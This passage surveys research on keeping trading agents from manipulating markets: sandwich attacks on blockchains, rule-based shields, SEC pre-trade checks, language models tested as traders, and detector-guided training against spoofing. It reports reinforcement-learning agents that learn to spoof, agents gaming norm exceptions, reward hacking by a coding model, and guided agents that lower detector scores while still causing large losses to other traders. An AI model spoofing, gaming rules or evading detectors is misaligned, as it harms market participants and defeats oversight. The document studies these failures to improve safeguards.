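The formula also explains why batching does little against a dishonest broker. If the broker's agent learns of a customer's order one second before sending it, and batches last 100 milliseconds, the agent can always buy in an earlier batch. Batches long enough to prevent this would delay everyone's trades.

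*How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) cites an estimate that races for speed account for about 20% of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares and cost roughly half a basis point, a third of the effective spread. This estimate measures the problem that batch auctions are meant to solve, so it is not evidence of how well they solve it. The paper also cites the explanation that exchanges have not adopted batching more widely because they earn money by selling faster access.

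According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), several European venues run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading. It describes a trade-off in which long intervals between auctions let prices go stale, while short ones leave some advantage to faster traders. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) adds that traders are disadvantaged by having to wait and by not knowing whether their orders will fill.

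### Hidden orders on blockchains

Blockchains provide the largest body of evidence on hiding orders. On Ethereum, trades traditionally wait in a public queue before they execute. A bot that sees a large purchase in the queue can buy before it and sell right after it, which traders call a sandwich attack. Many users now send trades through private channels, and other blockchains either have no public queue or restrict how traders can jump ahead in it.

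In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) searched three years of trading up to June 2026 for attacks on orders that had some form of protection.

| Blockchain | Protection | Attacks | Attackers' net profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | Private channels | 30,607 | $254,566 |
| Tron | Public queue, first come, first served | 38,567 | $642,542 |
| Base | One operator receives and orders trades | 1,889 | $2,416 |
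| Arbitrum | One operator receives and orders trades | 0 | none |
| Solana | Trades go directly to upcoming block producers | 28.0 million | $345 million |
| Monad | Trades go directly to upcoming block producers | 0 | none |

On Ethereum, Heimbach and colleagues also found 1.79 million attacks on public trades, almost 60 times as many as on private ones. Public trades fell from 60% of all trades to below 20% over the period, so their number can't explain so large a difference. Private channels probably protect users, although the figure for private trades counts only attacks by bots that specialise in them.

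Solana shows that hiding orders from the public is not enough if the people who handle them can exploit them or pass them on. Early in the period, a small group of block producers accounted for a disproportionate share of the attacks. Later attacks were concentrated among users of particular applications. Monad had been running for only about seven months, so its lack of attacks is weak evidence about its design.

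Some attackers may have combined information that was harmless separately. One Ethereum service published partial details of each trade with a scrambled identifier, while another mixed real trades with decoys. A bot could scramble the second service's identifiers in the same way and look for matches to pick out the real trades and learn more about them. On Base, some victims traded so predictably that the attacker did not need to see their orders.

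These attacks are hard to count. In *How to Serve Your Sandwich?*, Gogol, Schneider and colleagues (2026) studied networks that are built on Ethereum and keep pending trades private. They concluded that most of the attacks flagged by simple methods were false positives, and the median flagged attack lost money.

Lin, Li and Lai (2026), in *How Much Must a Private Mempool Hide?*, calculate how much a hidden order can reveal before an attack is certain to pay. In their model, the victim trades with a pool that holds $X$ units of the currency being spent, and the order cancels if it would return less than expected by more than a share $\tau$. If the attacker knows only that the order is at least $\ell$, the profit it can guarantee before costs is

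$$W = \frac{\tau \ell (X + \ell)}{X + \tau \ell}$$

Whether the attacker can guarantee a profit depends only on the smallest size the order could be, because buying first worsens the price proportionally more for a small order, and the attacker must not worsen it enough to trigger the cancellation. Suppose the pool holds 1,000,000 units, the tolerance is 1% and an attack costs 100. The attacker can then guarantee a profit only if it knows the order is larger than about 9,900. Learning that the order is between 20,000 and 25,000 would guarantee a profit of about 104 after costs, but a range of 5,000 to 50,000 would not be enough.

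An attacker willing to risk a loss may need less information. Lin and colleagues show that attacks can be profitable on average even when an order's size is completely hidden, if large orders are likely enough. Hiding whether the order is a purchase or a sale is more effective, because no single trade can front-run both.

### Inference from public data

Traders usually split large orders into many small ones, which makes the orders difficult to hide completely. The imbalance between random purchases and sales grows roughly with the square root of the number of trades, but a steady buyer adds to it with every purchase, so its buying eventually stands out. In an example from *How efficiency shapes market impact* (2011), where day traders generate four times as much volume as long-term traders, an observer could detect the large order after about 20 steps.

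An agent behind an information barrier could learn to do this too, even with orders its own firm is executing for a customer. If it uses only public data, it is not using the customer's confidential order, but the customer may still pay a higher price. Training it together with the firm's execution agent would make this more likely, because it could learn to recognise the execution agent's trading pattern. The firm could reduce the risk by training the two separately and varying how the execution agent splits its orders.

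Some traders reveal their plans voluntarily. On the exchange in *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* (2026), a trader can publicly announce a large order that the exchange then executes in pieces every 30 seconds. An agent that trades ahead of those pieces is using public information, so a rule against trading before any large order would be too broad.

Barriers also prevent some lawful uses of private information. An agent that cannot see a customer's block order cannot make the advance purchases that FINRA permits for filling it. A firm could assign these purchases to its execution agent, but that agent would need a separate check that the customer had consented and that each purchase served the customer's order.

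## Rule-based shields and pre-trade checks

Before a broker's agent buys shares to help fill a customer's block order, the firm can run a check, called a shield, that stops the purchase if the customer hasn't consented. A shield works regardless of what the agent has learned. Borjigin and He's agent, for example, kept to its volume cap only while its shield was on. But a shield can enforce a rule only if someone has written it in terms of data available to the shield.

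### Computing a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how to compute a shield from a rule and a rough model of the environment. The rule is written in temporal logic, which adds time operators such as $G$ ("at every step") and $X$ ("at the next step") to "and", "or" and "not".

One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres. It must never overflow or run dry, and its inlet valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Part of the rule is

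$$G(0 < \text{level} < 100) \;\wedge\; G\big((\text{closed} \wedge X\,\text{open}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{open} \wedge XXX\,\text{open})\big)$$

The second half means that if the valve is closed now and open at the next step, it must stay open for the two steps after that.

The model of the tank specifies little more than limits on flow. Between one and two litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and at most one litre flows out. The method treats control of the tank as a game in which the agent sets the valve and the environment chooses any flow within those limits. It starts with every state that obeys the rule and removes those from which the environment could force a violation, until it finds no more. The shield allows an action only if it is certain to lead to one of the remaining states.

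Suppose the tank holds 95 litres. Opening the valve would do no harm in the next second, so a filter that tested only the immediate result of each action would allow it. But the valve would then have to stay open for three seconds, and up to six litres could flow in, which could make the tank overflow. The computed shield therefore never lets the agent open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

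A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the agent choose and replace the action if it is unsafe. The second design also works with a policy that has finished training. If the agent trains with the second design, the shield has to stay on afterwards, because the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions. One version credits the unsafe action with the reward that the replacement earned, so the agent has no reason to stop choosing it.

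Many environments are too random for a strict guarantee. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe shields that allow an action if its risk is below a threshold $\delta$. The risk of action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\mathrm{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{\min}(s')$$

where $p_{\min}(s')$ is the chance of a violation from state $s'$ if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. If every action is above the threshold, the shield allows the least risky one.

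The threshold applies to each action separately, so risk can accumulate. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.05 and an action has a 5% chance of causing a violation but otherwise returns the agent to a completely safe state. The shield allows the action every time, but an agent that takes it 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one violation.

### The limits of the guarantee

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded agent never breaks the rule if the model of the environment is correct, and that the shield blocks no more than it must to guard against everything the model allows. In their water-tank example, if three litres a second flowed in, more than the model allows, the tank could overflow even though the shield worked as designed.

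In a market, the environment includes other traders, and nobody knows firm limits on how they will respond. A shield that had to keep the agent from moving the price by more than 1%, whatever other traders did, might block almost every order. Pranger and Könighofer built software that makes shields easier to add to ordinary training programs, but the user still has to supply the model.

The rule is a bigger obstacle than the model. A rule of this kind specifies which sequences of observations and actions are permitted. The market maker and the spoofer described earlier produced identical sequences, so any rule based on order records must permit both or forbid both, however good the model is.

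Giving the shield more observations might help. The market maker cancelled because a related contract had just fallen in price, so a shield that tracked that price could allow cancellations only after such a fall. But lawful traders cancel for many reasons, and the rule's author would have to list them all.

Alternatively, a firm could adopt a stricter rule than the law requires. The trading equivalent of the valve rule is a minimum time that every order must stay in the book. Bait orders would then be more likely to fill, but so would a market maker's stale quotes, and withdrawing those is one of the main lawful reasons to cancel. Byrd also tried the most extreme version of such a rule, an agent with no cancel action.

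Front-running is easier to write rules about because the broker has a record of its customers' pending orders. A shield could block the firm's own purchases of a stock while a customer's large purchase is waiting. However, the block can reveal an order that the firm has otherwise hidden from the agent. If "buy" disappears from the agent's list of permitted actions only when a customer is about to buy, the agent can learn that its absence predicts a large purchase. Letting the agent choose "buy" and then substituting another action has the same problem, since the agent can see that it holds no new shares.

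### Exceptions and conflicts

Many legal prohibitions have exceptions, and some of the exceptions have exceptions of their own. FINRA bans trading ahead of a block order but allows trades that help fill the order with the customer's consent, unless the firm puts its own interests first.

Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, handles rules that depend on context with a program called a normative supervisor. It translates the agent's situation and the relevant norms into defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations and permissions in which further facts can overturn a conclusion. The supervisor uses a theorem prover's conclusions to decide whether to punish the agent during training. The agent learns to avoid violations as an objective separate from its task. Neufeld reports that this works whatever the size of the punishment, whereas a fixed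 penalty subtracted from profit fails if it is too small.

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis, builds on this work. Alcaraz represents exceptions as arguments that attack a norm or one another. One example is an autonomous taxi that must not stop on the road:

```
parking space nearby ---> vehicle is a taxi ---> no stopping on the road
```

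Each arrow is an attack. The program accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and repeats. If there is a parking space nearby, the program rejects the exception for taxis and the ban applies. Otherwise, the exception holds and the taxi may stop. Several parties, such as the taxi company and the police, can contribute arguments. When two arguments attack each other and the rest of the graph does not determine which to accept, the program can use a ranking of the parties to choose.

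The agent learns one estimate of future reward and another of future violations. It first narrows its choice to the actions with the fewest expected violations, then takes the one with the highest expected reward. In the following example, a customer is waiting in a city with a 50 km/h speed limit, and there is a parking space nearby.

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
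| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |

The agent drives at 50 km/h, and no increase in the reward for stopping would change that. Under a Lagrangian method, however, a large enough reward can outweigh the multiplier. Alcaraz also proposes a tolerance for small expected violations, which would again allow some profitable violations, much as a cost budget does.

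This approach also works when norms conflict. Suppose an exchange requires a market maker to keep bidding while the firm's risk limit forbids further purchases. A strict shield would block every action, but Alcaraz's agent would choose the action it expected to break the fewest norms.

In a simulated taxi on a small grid, the agent quickly learned to avoid violations while earning close to the best possible reward. But because it relies on learned estimates, it cannot guarantee that it will avoid violations, as a shield can.

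FINRA's rule would fit the same kind of graph. The customer's consent would attack the ban, and evidence that the firm had put its own interests first would attack the exception for consent. The supervisor could organise the legal reasoning and, given the right facts, reach the right conclusion. But an order record has no field for whose interests came first, so someone else would have to answer that question, which is the hardest factual one.

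Exceptions also let an agent game the norms, much as other agents game their rewards. Alcaraz describes this as norm avoidance. For example, a taxi that may speed when its passenger is late could drive slowly until the passenger is late, and then speed.

### Checks required of brokers

American brokers have had to run pre-trade checks since 2011 under Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the year before. Before then, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier, without any checks. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) illustrates the danger with a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and so would place $720 million of orders in two minutes.

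An SEC rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed a credit or capital limit, have an implausible price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Brokers must also block orders in securities the customer may not trade, and orders that violate requirements that apply before an order is entered, such as trading halts. With limited exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself, so a customer's trading agent could not adjust them. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) confirms that the checks apply to all orders, including market makers' quotes and computer-generated orders. The rule does not apply to futures, the market in which Michael Coscia spoofed.

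The SEC classes monitoring for manipulation as a post-trade duty and does not require brokers to do it immediately. This is reasonable, since lawful and manipulative orders can look the same on arrival, but an agent that has learned to spoof could therefore pass every pre-trade check the rule requires.

The credit check might incidentally limit bait orders, but only weakly if the broker discounts orders that are unlikely to fill. Brokers must measure a customer's exposure by the orders entered, so a bid for 500 contracts uses up credit even if it never trades. The SEC allows the discount because some active traders complete only a small share of their orders. Bait orders are meant not to fill, so an accurate model would discount them heavily.

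Checks can also fail because firms configure them badly. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists problems such as unreasonable capital limits and price checks that exclude certain order types, including some used by market makers.

### TradeGauntlet's checks and detector

Nandi and colleagues designed their TradeGauntlet simulator to test stricter checks than the SEC requires. Its order book has three price levels on each side, with 10 lots at each. Most of the limits are multiples of the reference depth, the median quantity that other traders have at the best bid and ask. This depth is usually 10 lots.

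The per-order check rejects a limit order if:

- it is larger than twice the reference depth;
- it would place the account's orders at a third price on the same side of the book; or
- it would trade against the account's own standing order.

This check would reject a bid for 60 lots but accept six bids for 10 lots at the same price. The aggregate check prevents this by limiting the account's total standing quantity on each side, including the new order, to twice the reference depth. The simulator can also throttle an account that cancels too much. It rejects new orders if the account has placed at least 20 orders in the past half hour and its cancellations exceed 90% of that number.

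A separate detector examines the orders that pass these checks. It raises an alert if the account trades with itself, or if the account trades on one side of the book and soon afterwards cancels a suspicious display on the other. A suspicious display can be a single very large order, orders at three or more prices, or several orders that are large in total.

### Language models as traders

Nandi and colleagues ran 1,680 simulated sessions in which a language model traded. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 traded in 1,440 of them and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 240. Each session lasted 12 minutes. Once a minute, the model received the order book, its own orders and trades, and the reason any order was rejected, and replied with new orders. Its task was either to buy 40 lots cheaply or to make a market by quoting prices to buy and to sell. In half the sessions, the prompt also contained a one-sentence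 reminder about conduct.

Neither model triggered an alert on the buying task. The table shows the results for market making. Two-sided fills are the smaller of the lots bought and the lots sold.

| Model and prompt | Checks | Sessions with an alert | Average two-sided fills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, task only | None | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet, task only | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | None | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
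| Sonnet, with reminder | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |
| Haiku, task only | None | 2 of 120 | 13.3 |
| Haiku, task only | Per-order | 0 of 120 | 13.1 |
| Haiku, task only | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 14.0 |
| Haiku, with reminder | None | 1 of 120 | 10.9 |
| Haiku, with reminder | Per-order | 0 of 120 | 10.4 |
| Haiku, with reminder | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 10.5 |

Every alert was a self-match, meaning a new order traded against the model's own earlier quote. This looks more like careless quoting than an attempt to mislead anyone. The sessions therefore contain no example of a language model spoofing and don't test whether the checks would have stopped it.

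The checks, including the per-order limits, reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills by about 15% overall. Of its 89 rejected orders, 63 broke the limit on the number of prices, 16 would have been self-matches, and nine exceeded the aggregate cap. Most rejections therefore came from a limit that did nothing to prevent the problem Sonnet actually had. A firm could probably have avoided much of this reduction by blocking only self-matches.

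The reminder worked nearly as well for Sonnet. Without checks, it reduced sessions with alerts from 10 to two. Nandi and colleagues estimate the effect at 11 percentage points, but their average includes sessions in which the checks had already ruled out alerts. In the unchecked sessions, the difference is about 27 points. They found no clear effect on Sonnet's fills.

Haiku rarely traded with itself, so it had little to gain from the reminder, which reduced its two-sided fills by 2.8 lots on average. Haiku also sent more unusable replies with the reminder, which left 45 of its 360 market-making sessions incomplete, compared with four of 360 without it.

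### Why there were no alerts

With the aggregate check on, the agent could not have triggered the detector for large total displays. Nandi and colleagues prove this by comparing the two limits. The check allows a total of up to $m$ times the reference depth, and the detector alerts only at $k$ times or more. In their simulator, $m = 2$ and $k = 3$.

Consider any group of the account's orders standing on one side of the book when it trades on the other. Let $d_i$ be the reference depth when order $i$ arrived, and $r_i$ the part of that order still standing. An alert requires

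$$\sum_i r_i \;\ge\; k \max_i d_i$$

1. Let $j$ be the last order in the group to arrive. The check accepted it only because the total standing quantity on that side, including $j$, was at most $m\,d_j$.
2. After that, the orders in the group could only shrink, through trades or cancellations. Their total is therefore still at most $m\,d_j$ when the account trades on the other side.
3. Since $d_j$ cannot exceed the largest depth in the group, the total is at most $m \max_i d_i$.
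4. Because $m$ is less than $k$, this is below the quantity needed for an alert.

If the reference depth stays at 10 lots, the account can never have more than 20 lots standing on one side, but the detector needs 30.

With all of these checks on, none of the other alerts can occur either. The detector flags a single order of at least three times the reference depth, but the per-order check allows no more than twice that depth. The detector also flags orders at three prices, where the check allows only two, and self-matches, which the check blocks.

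The proof does not depend on what the agent is trying to do. An honest agent and a spoofer would both have a 100% chance of producing no alerts, so by Bayes' rule

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{spoofer} \mid \text{no alerts})}{\Pr(\text{honest} \mid \text{no alerts})} = \frac{1}{1} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{spoofer})}{\Pr(\text{honest})}$$

and a clean record gives the firm no reason to change its opinion of the agent.

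Rejected orders are more informative than the alert count. Sonnet's 16 blocked self-matches show that it was still making the same mistake, although alerts had dropped to zero. Nandi and colleagues recommend recording each attempted order and the reason for accepting or rejecting it. A firm could also run its detector on attempted orders, or set the detector's thresholds below those of the checks.

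### How much gain the caps removed

Strategies optimised to profit from moving the price still gained without triggering any written conduct rules. Nandi and colleagues use their measure $D$, the gain from the price response, to estimate how much of this gain the aggregate cap removed. The table shows the highest $D$ they observed, in tick-lots per session.

| Price response | No checks | Cap at twice the reference depth | Reduction |
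|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated from Microsoft | 5.03 | 2.84 | 44% |
| Estimated from Intel | 3.32 | 2.04 | 39% |
| Deliberately strong | 9.98 | 6.24 | 37% |

A cap equal to the reference depth removed 59% to 67%. These percentages are rough because the researchers picked the highest scores after seeing the test results, and some scores come from different test sessions.

The cap removed less of the gain when only orders close to the best price could move the market, which is probably more realistic. In that case, at twice the reference depth, the cap removed 24% of the gain for Intel and none for Microsoft. The stricter cap removed roughly half.

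An earlier test shows how easily an assumption about the market can make a cap look perfect. With three levels of 10 lots on each side, an account that displays $m$ times the reference depth on one side creates an imbalance of

$$I = \frac{m}{6+m}$$

At a cap of $m = 2$, the imbalance is 0.25. If prices respond only when the imbalance exceeds 0.4, the cap removes the test script's entire gain. If they respond above 0.2, the cap removes none of the gain, and $D$ stays at 48. A firm that tested its cap only in the first simulated market would wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

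### Costs to lawful traders

The checks' effects varied widely among lawful traders. A small market maker and two programs that gradually bought shares lost almost nothing under the cap at twice the reference depth. The table shows the average change in lots traded per session for two larger market makers, one that replaces its quotes often and one that leaves them standing for minutes at a time.

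| Market maker | Cap at twice depth | The same cap with the throttle | Cap equal to depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, frequent quotes | +1.7 | −5.7 | −60.2 |
| Patient | −23.3 | −23.3 | −74.5 |

The patient market maker lost 31% of its volume under the looser cap, but its profit did not change detectably and it held less inventory. Lost volume can therefore overstate the harm to the trader, although other traders may have found fewer offers to trade against. The stricter cap removed more of the manipulative gain than the looser cap, but it also shut both market makers out almost completely.

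The throttle was the main problem for the market maker that updated its quotes often. In hour-long sessions under a different price response, the cap and throttle together reduced its average volume from about 301 lots to 74. If Coscia was right that high-frequency traders commonly cancel 98% of their orders, a 90% limit would stop many of them repeatedly.

The written conduct rules can also flag lawful trading. They covered only orders cancelled within three minutes. Two market makers traded lawfully and almost identically, but the one that replaced its quotes every 170 seconds triggered alerts in 39 of 40 sessions, while the one that replaced them every 190 seconds triggered none.

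Nandi and colleagues also trained a detector on examples of manipulative and lawful sessions, using seven features of the order stream, such as the share of displayed quantity that the account cancelled. The detector caught all 2,400 test sessions of the optimised strategies that had escaped the written rules. However, it also flagged 15 of the large market maker's 100 sessions, compared with none of the 400 sessions of the other lawful traders. The false-alert rate was therefore 3% on average but 15% for the market maker.

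The perfect detection rate probably overstates how well the detector would work in a real market. Its training examples came from the same family of strategies as the test sessions. It also gave the most weight to the share of an account's trading done with market orders, which all the manipulative strategies used and the lawful programs mostly avoided. The detector may therefore have learned to recognise the researchers' scripts more than manipulation in general.

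## Training with a learned detector of forbidden conduct

A detector can also be used to train an agent. Constraints and shields require a definition of spoofing, but a detector can be learned from examples alone. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd used a detector to guide a trading agent that had discovered spoofing on its own when trained without one. Byrd believed this was the first method to discourage inadvertent spoofing during training.

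### A market with a built-in spoofer

Public market data does not show which orders came from the same trader, so it cannot supply the examples. Byrd instead simulated whole trading days in ABIDES, which records who sends each order. The market had 500 random traders, who bid and offered around a private valuation, and 500 value traders, who traded when the price differed from their own valuation. Only the ten fast order-book traders used standing orders to predict short-term price moves, so only they could be misled directly by bait orders.

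Byrd then added a hand-coded spoofer. It buys shares at a reasonable price, posts bids just below the best bid and waits for other traders to push the price up. As the price moves, it shifts its bids to stay close to the best one without trading. Finally it sells the shares and cancels the bids.

The strategy worked over 1,160 simulated days with various settings. The order-book traders lost money, though the one nearest the exchange lost least. The random and value traders gained a little, presumably because the order-book traders normally profit at their expense. Larger bids did more harm, up to a limit.

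### The detector

Byrd cut each trader's record into blocks of 20 consecutive actions, about 2.6 million blocks in total. He labeled a block as spoofing if it came from the spoofer, except on days when the spoofer ran in an honest mode without bait. About 3.2% of the blocks had this label. Each action had four features: whether it was an order or a cancellation, whether it was to buy or sell, its price relative to the best price, and its size. A neural network learned to give each block a score $\Theta$ between 0 and 1.

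The table shows how one type of network did with different features on test data that included about 17,000 spoofing blocks.

| Features | False alerts | Spoofing blocks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0 | 15,537 |
| Price | 294,816 | 7,055 |
| Buy or sell | 3,411 | 18 |
| Order or cancellation | 556 | 18 |
| Order or cancellation, and buy or sell | 88 | 4 |

Adding price and size did not improve the detector, so the final version uses neither. It is a convolutional network, which detects short patterns in the sequence. It produced 36 false alerts and one miss.

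These results are suspiciously good. If a list of orders and cancellations is enough to recognise the spoofer, its trading pattern must have been unlike any other trader's in that market. Byrd describes no market maker that keeps replacing its quotes, which is the lawful trader most likely to look similar. All the spoofing examples also came from one program with different settings, so the detector may have learned to recognise that program, a weakness it shares with Nandi and colleagues' learned detector. It also ignores order size, so it gives the same score to a bid for 10 shares and a bid for 2,500.

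### Agents without guidance

Before training any agent, Byrd wrote two fixed policies to check that both honest trading and spoofing could make money. The honest policy, which bought when the price was low and sold at a profit target, earned $517 a day, while the spoofing policy earned $48,627.

The first learning agent could only buy at the market price, sell or wait. It could not post bids or cancel orders. After ten days of training, it earned $405 a day and lost money on 5% of days. Its detector score was practically zero, as expected for an agent that could not post bait.

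The unconstrained agent could also post, refresh and cancel bids, and it learned to spoof. Its detector score averaged 0.755 across all the bid sizes Byrd tried. The table gives average daily results, with losses for each order-book trader except the one nearest the exchange.

| Shares per bid | Agent's profit | Loss per order-book trader |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | $23,644 | $118,565 |
| 1,000 | $100,450 | $293,520 |
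| 1,250 | $119,480 | $499,619 |
| 1,500 | $120,997 | $546,697 |
| 2,000 | $96,195 | $614,292 |
| 2,500 | $61,764 | $756,587 |

Profit peaked at 1,500 shares, but the losses kept growing. The agent itself occasionally lost a great deal, which Byrd attributes to bait orders that were executed by accident.

*From Single to Multi-Agent AI Traders* (Warlick, 2024), a student project that Byrd supervised, replaced the agent's table of values with a neural network. The new agent also learned to spoof, but it often found ways to profit without spoofing. Warlick suspects it was better at inferring hidden patterns in the market. A more capable learner may therefore have less need to spoof, although one small project is weak evidence for that.

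### Reward shaping

Byrd tried two ways of guiding the agent with the detector. Reward shaping changes what the agent earns when it closes a profitable position:

$$r' = r \times [1 - \Theta(a_0{:}a_{19})]$$

where $a_0{:}a_{19}$ are the agent's last 20 actions as the exchange sees them. If the agent gains $100 and the detector's score is 0.9, the agent receives a reward of $10. If the score is 1, it receives nothing.

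The formula can cancel a flagged profit but adds no penalty, so even when the detector is certain, a successful spoof is worth as much as doing nothing, apart from small request costs. When the detector is less certain, spoofing can still pay more than honest trading. If a spoof earns $100 and an honest trade $10, the honest trade is better only when the spoof's score is above 0.9. The gap between spoofing and honest profits was much wider in Byrd's market. The fixed spoofing policy had an average score of 0.842, and reducing every gain by that share would leave about $7,700 a day, 15 times what the honest policy earned.

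Experiments on a coding model suggest that this weakness matters. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model for passing visible tests, under a prompt that allowed shortcuts such as hard-coding the expected outputs, and subtracted $\lambda$ times a detector's score from the reward. For a passing solution, $\lambda = 1$ gives $1 - \Theta$, as in Byrd's formula, but the penalty here also applies to failed attempts. Without a penalty, 82% of passing solutions involved cheating. At $\lambda = 1$, the share after 120 training steps was still 30% with one detector and 39% with another. At $\lambda = 10$, it was below 5% with both.

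In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that withholding the reward only from detected cheating can favour concealed cheating over honest work. Removing the reward for all cheating does not have this effect. In trading, the closest equivalent to this approach is a path-specific objective, which takes away the gain from moving the price whether or not a detector flags it.

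### Action reranking

The other method leaves the reward alone and changes how the agent chooses. Byrd's agents pick actions at random, with higher chances for actions they value more. Reranking shrinks each action's value by its detector score before the choice:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)\,[1-\Theta(a,\,a_0:a_{18})]}}{\sum_j e^{Q(s,j)\,[1-\Theta(j,\,a_0:a_{18})]}}$$

The program scores a candidate action by adding it to the last 19 actions and running the detector on the resulting sequence. A cancellation's score therefore depends on the actions before it, as the definition of spoofing requires.

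Suppose the agent has three options, with these invented values and scores.

| Action | Value $Q$ | Score $\Theta$ | Chance before reranking | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post a bid | 2 | 0.9 | 62.9% | 21.9% |
| Sell | 1 | 0 | 23.1% | 48.6% |
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 0 | 14.0% | 29.5% |

The suspicious bid falls from first choice to last, but the agent still posts it about a fifth of the time. Even with a score of 1, the agent would post it 19% of the time, because the formula can't lower a value below zero and the agent can still choose an action valued at zero.

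Shrinking also makes an action more likely when its value is negative and the detector score is high. If the bid were worth −2 instead of 2, reranking would raise its value to −0.2, and the agent would post it 15.8% of the time instead of 3.0%. This probably did little harm in Byrd's market, where spoofing was very profitable and so had positive values. It would matter more where spoofing usually loses money, or early in training, when the agent's estimates are poor. Subtracting a penalty from the value avoids the problem.

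Reranking also requires the detector to keep running after training, much like a shield. An agent trained by reward shaping can run without it.

### What happened to the spoofing

The next table compares all the agents. The dollar figures are average daily gains and losses per trader. The fastest order-book trader is the one nearest the exchange.

| Agent | Detector score | Agent's profit | Other order-book traders | Fastest order-book trader | Value traders | Random traders |
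|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest policy | 0.000 | 517 | −1,654 | 1,985 | −30 | 55 |
| Restricted learner | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 | 2,123 | −32 | 59 |
| Guided by reranking | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 | −12,070 | 227 | 1,263 |
| Guided by reward shaping | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 | −10,882 | 263 | 1,268 |
| Spoofing policy | 0.842 | 48,627 | −158,853 | −14,827 | 531 | 2,261 |
| Unconstrained learner | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 | −214,718 | 3,413 | 10,510 |

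Byrd concludes that the guided agents earn good profits without learning to spoof. Their scores are at most about a tenth of the unconstrained learner's, they avoid its rare catastrophic losses, and they make other traders' results much less volatile.

It is much less clear that the harm stopped. Most order-book traders each lost about $84,000 to $86,000 a day with a guided agent in the market, compared with about $1,700 with an honest one. Together, the ten order-book traders lost about $768,000 a day with the reranked agent, 35 times what that agent earned. Nearly all the rest of that money went to the random and value traders. An owner who looked only at the agent's own account would have little idea how large its effect was.

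The reranked agent's detector score was also 95% lower than the fixed spoofing policy's, but most order-book traders' losses were only 47% lower. Occasional detectable spoofing can't explain this gap. An agent that followed the spoofing policy 5% of the time and the honest policy otherwise would have about the same score as the reranked agent, but it would earn only about $3,000 a day, and most order-book traders would lose about $10,000. Most of the reranked agent's profit, and most of the damage, must therefore have come from conduct that the detector scores as clean.

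There is a possible innocent explanation. The guided agents could post bids, and they may have been willing to have some of them filled. Order-book traders would react to those bids too. Neither the honest policy nor the restricted learner ever posted a bid, so the study doesn't show how much an honest agent that posted bids would earn or how much others would lose to it. Byrd also doesn't report how many of the guided agents' bids filled. Running the same agents in a market where prices don't respond to displayed orders, as Nandi and colleagues did with their scripts, would show how much of the profit depended on other traders' reactions.

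The comparison with the unconstrained learner is also less favourable to the guided agents than it looks. The unconstrained learner's detector score in the final table is an average over all six bid sizes, but its profit is for 2,500 shares, the second least profitable size. Byrd reports that guidance preserved 30% to 40% of the spoofing agents' profit, but this falls to 17% to 18% when measured against the most profitable size. Order-book traders also lost the most at 2,500 shares, which makes the guided agents look less harmful. At 750 shares, the unconstrained learner earned $23,644 and cost most order-book traders $118,565 each, which is close to the guided agents' results. Byrd does not give the guided agents' bid size, so it is hard to say which size is the fair comparison.

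The agents had been trained to get low scores from the same detector that produced these scores, so the low scores are weak evidence that the agents had stopped spoofing.

### Norms from stories and games

Byrd took reranking from research on teaching social norms to agents in text games. That research began with *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip that shows two boys in the same situation. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so every panel is already labeled as good or bad behavior. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) trained language models on half of 1,387 sentences from the strip. The best model classified 91% of the other half correctly. Human volunteers scored 82%, which suggests that the model had partly learned the comic's own conventions.

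Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, used that classifier to guide agents in three small text worlds. One of their methods multiplied the game's reward by the classifier's score for "normative" minus its score for "non-normative". Unlike Byrd's $1 - \Theta$, this difference can be negative, so it can turn the gain from a bad action into a loss.

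In a world where a superhero could stop a bank robbery by violence or persuasion, agents without guidance chose violence because it was quicker. Agents trained with the multiplied reward almost always chose persuasion. In a post office where helping people reduced the agent's reward, only reranking produced much helpfulness, and the agent's task score fell to about 40% of the best observed.

The classifier was unreliable outside the comic. On average it rated "annoy teammates" and "shoot robbers" as more normative than not. Volunteers had written several descriptions of each action, and with one set the superhero agent went back to mixing violence with persuasion. A trading detector classifies orders instead of sentences, but it could fail in a similar way if a new market or order type changes how the same conduct looks in the data.

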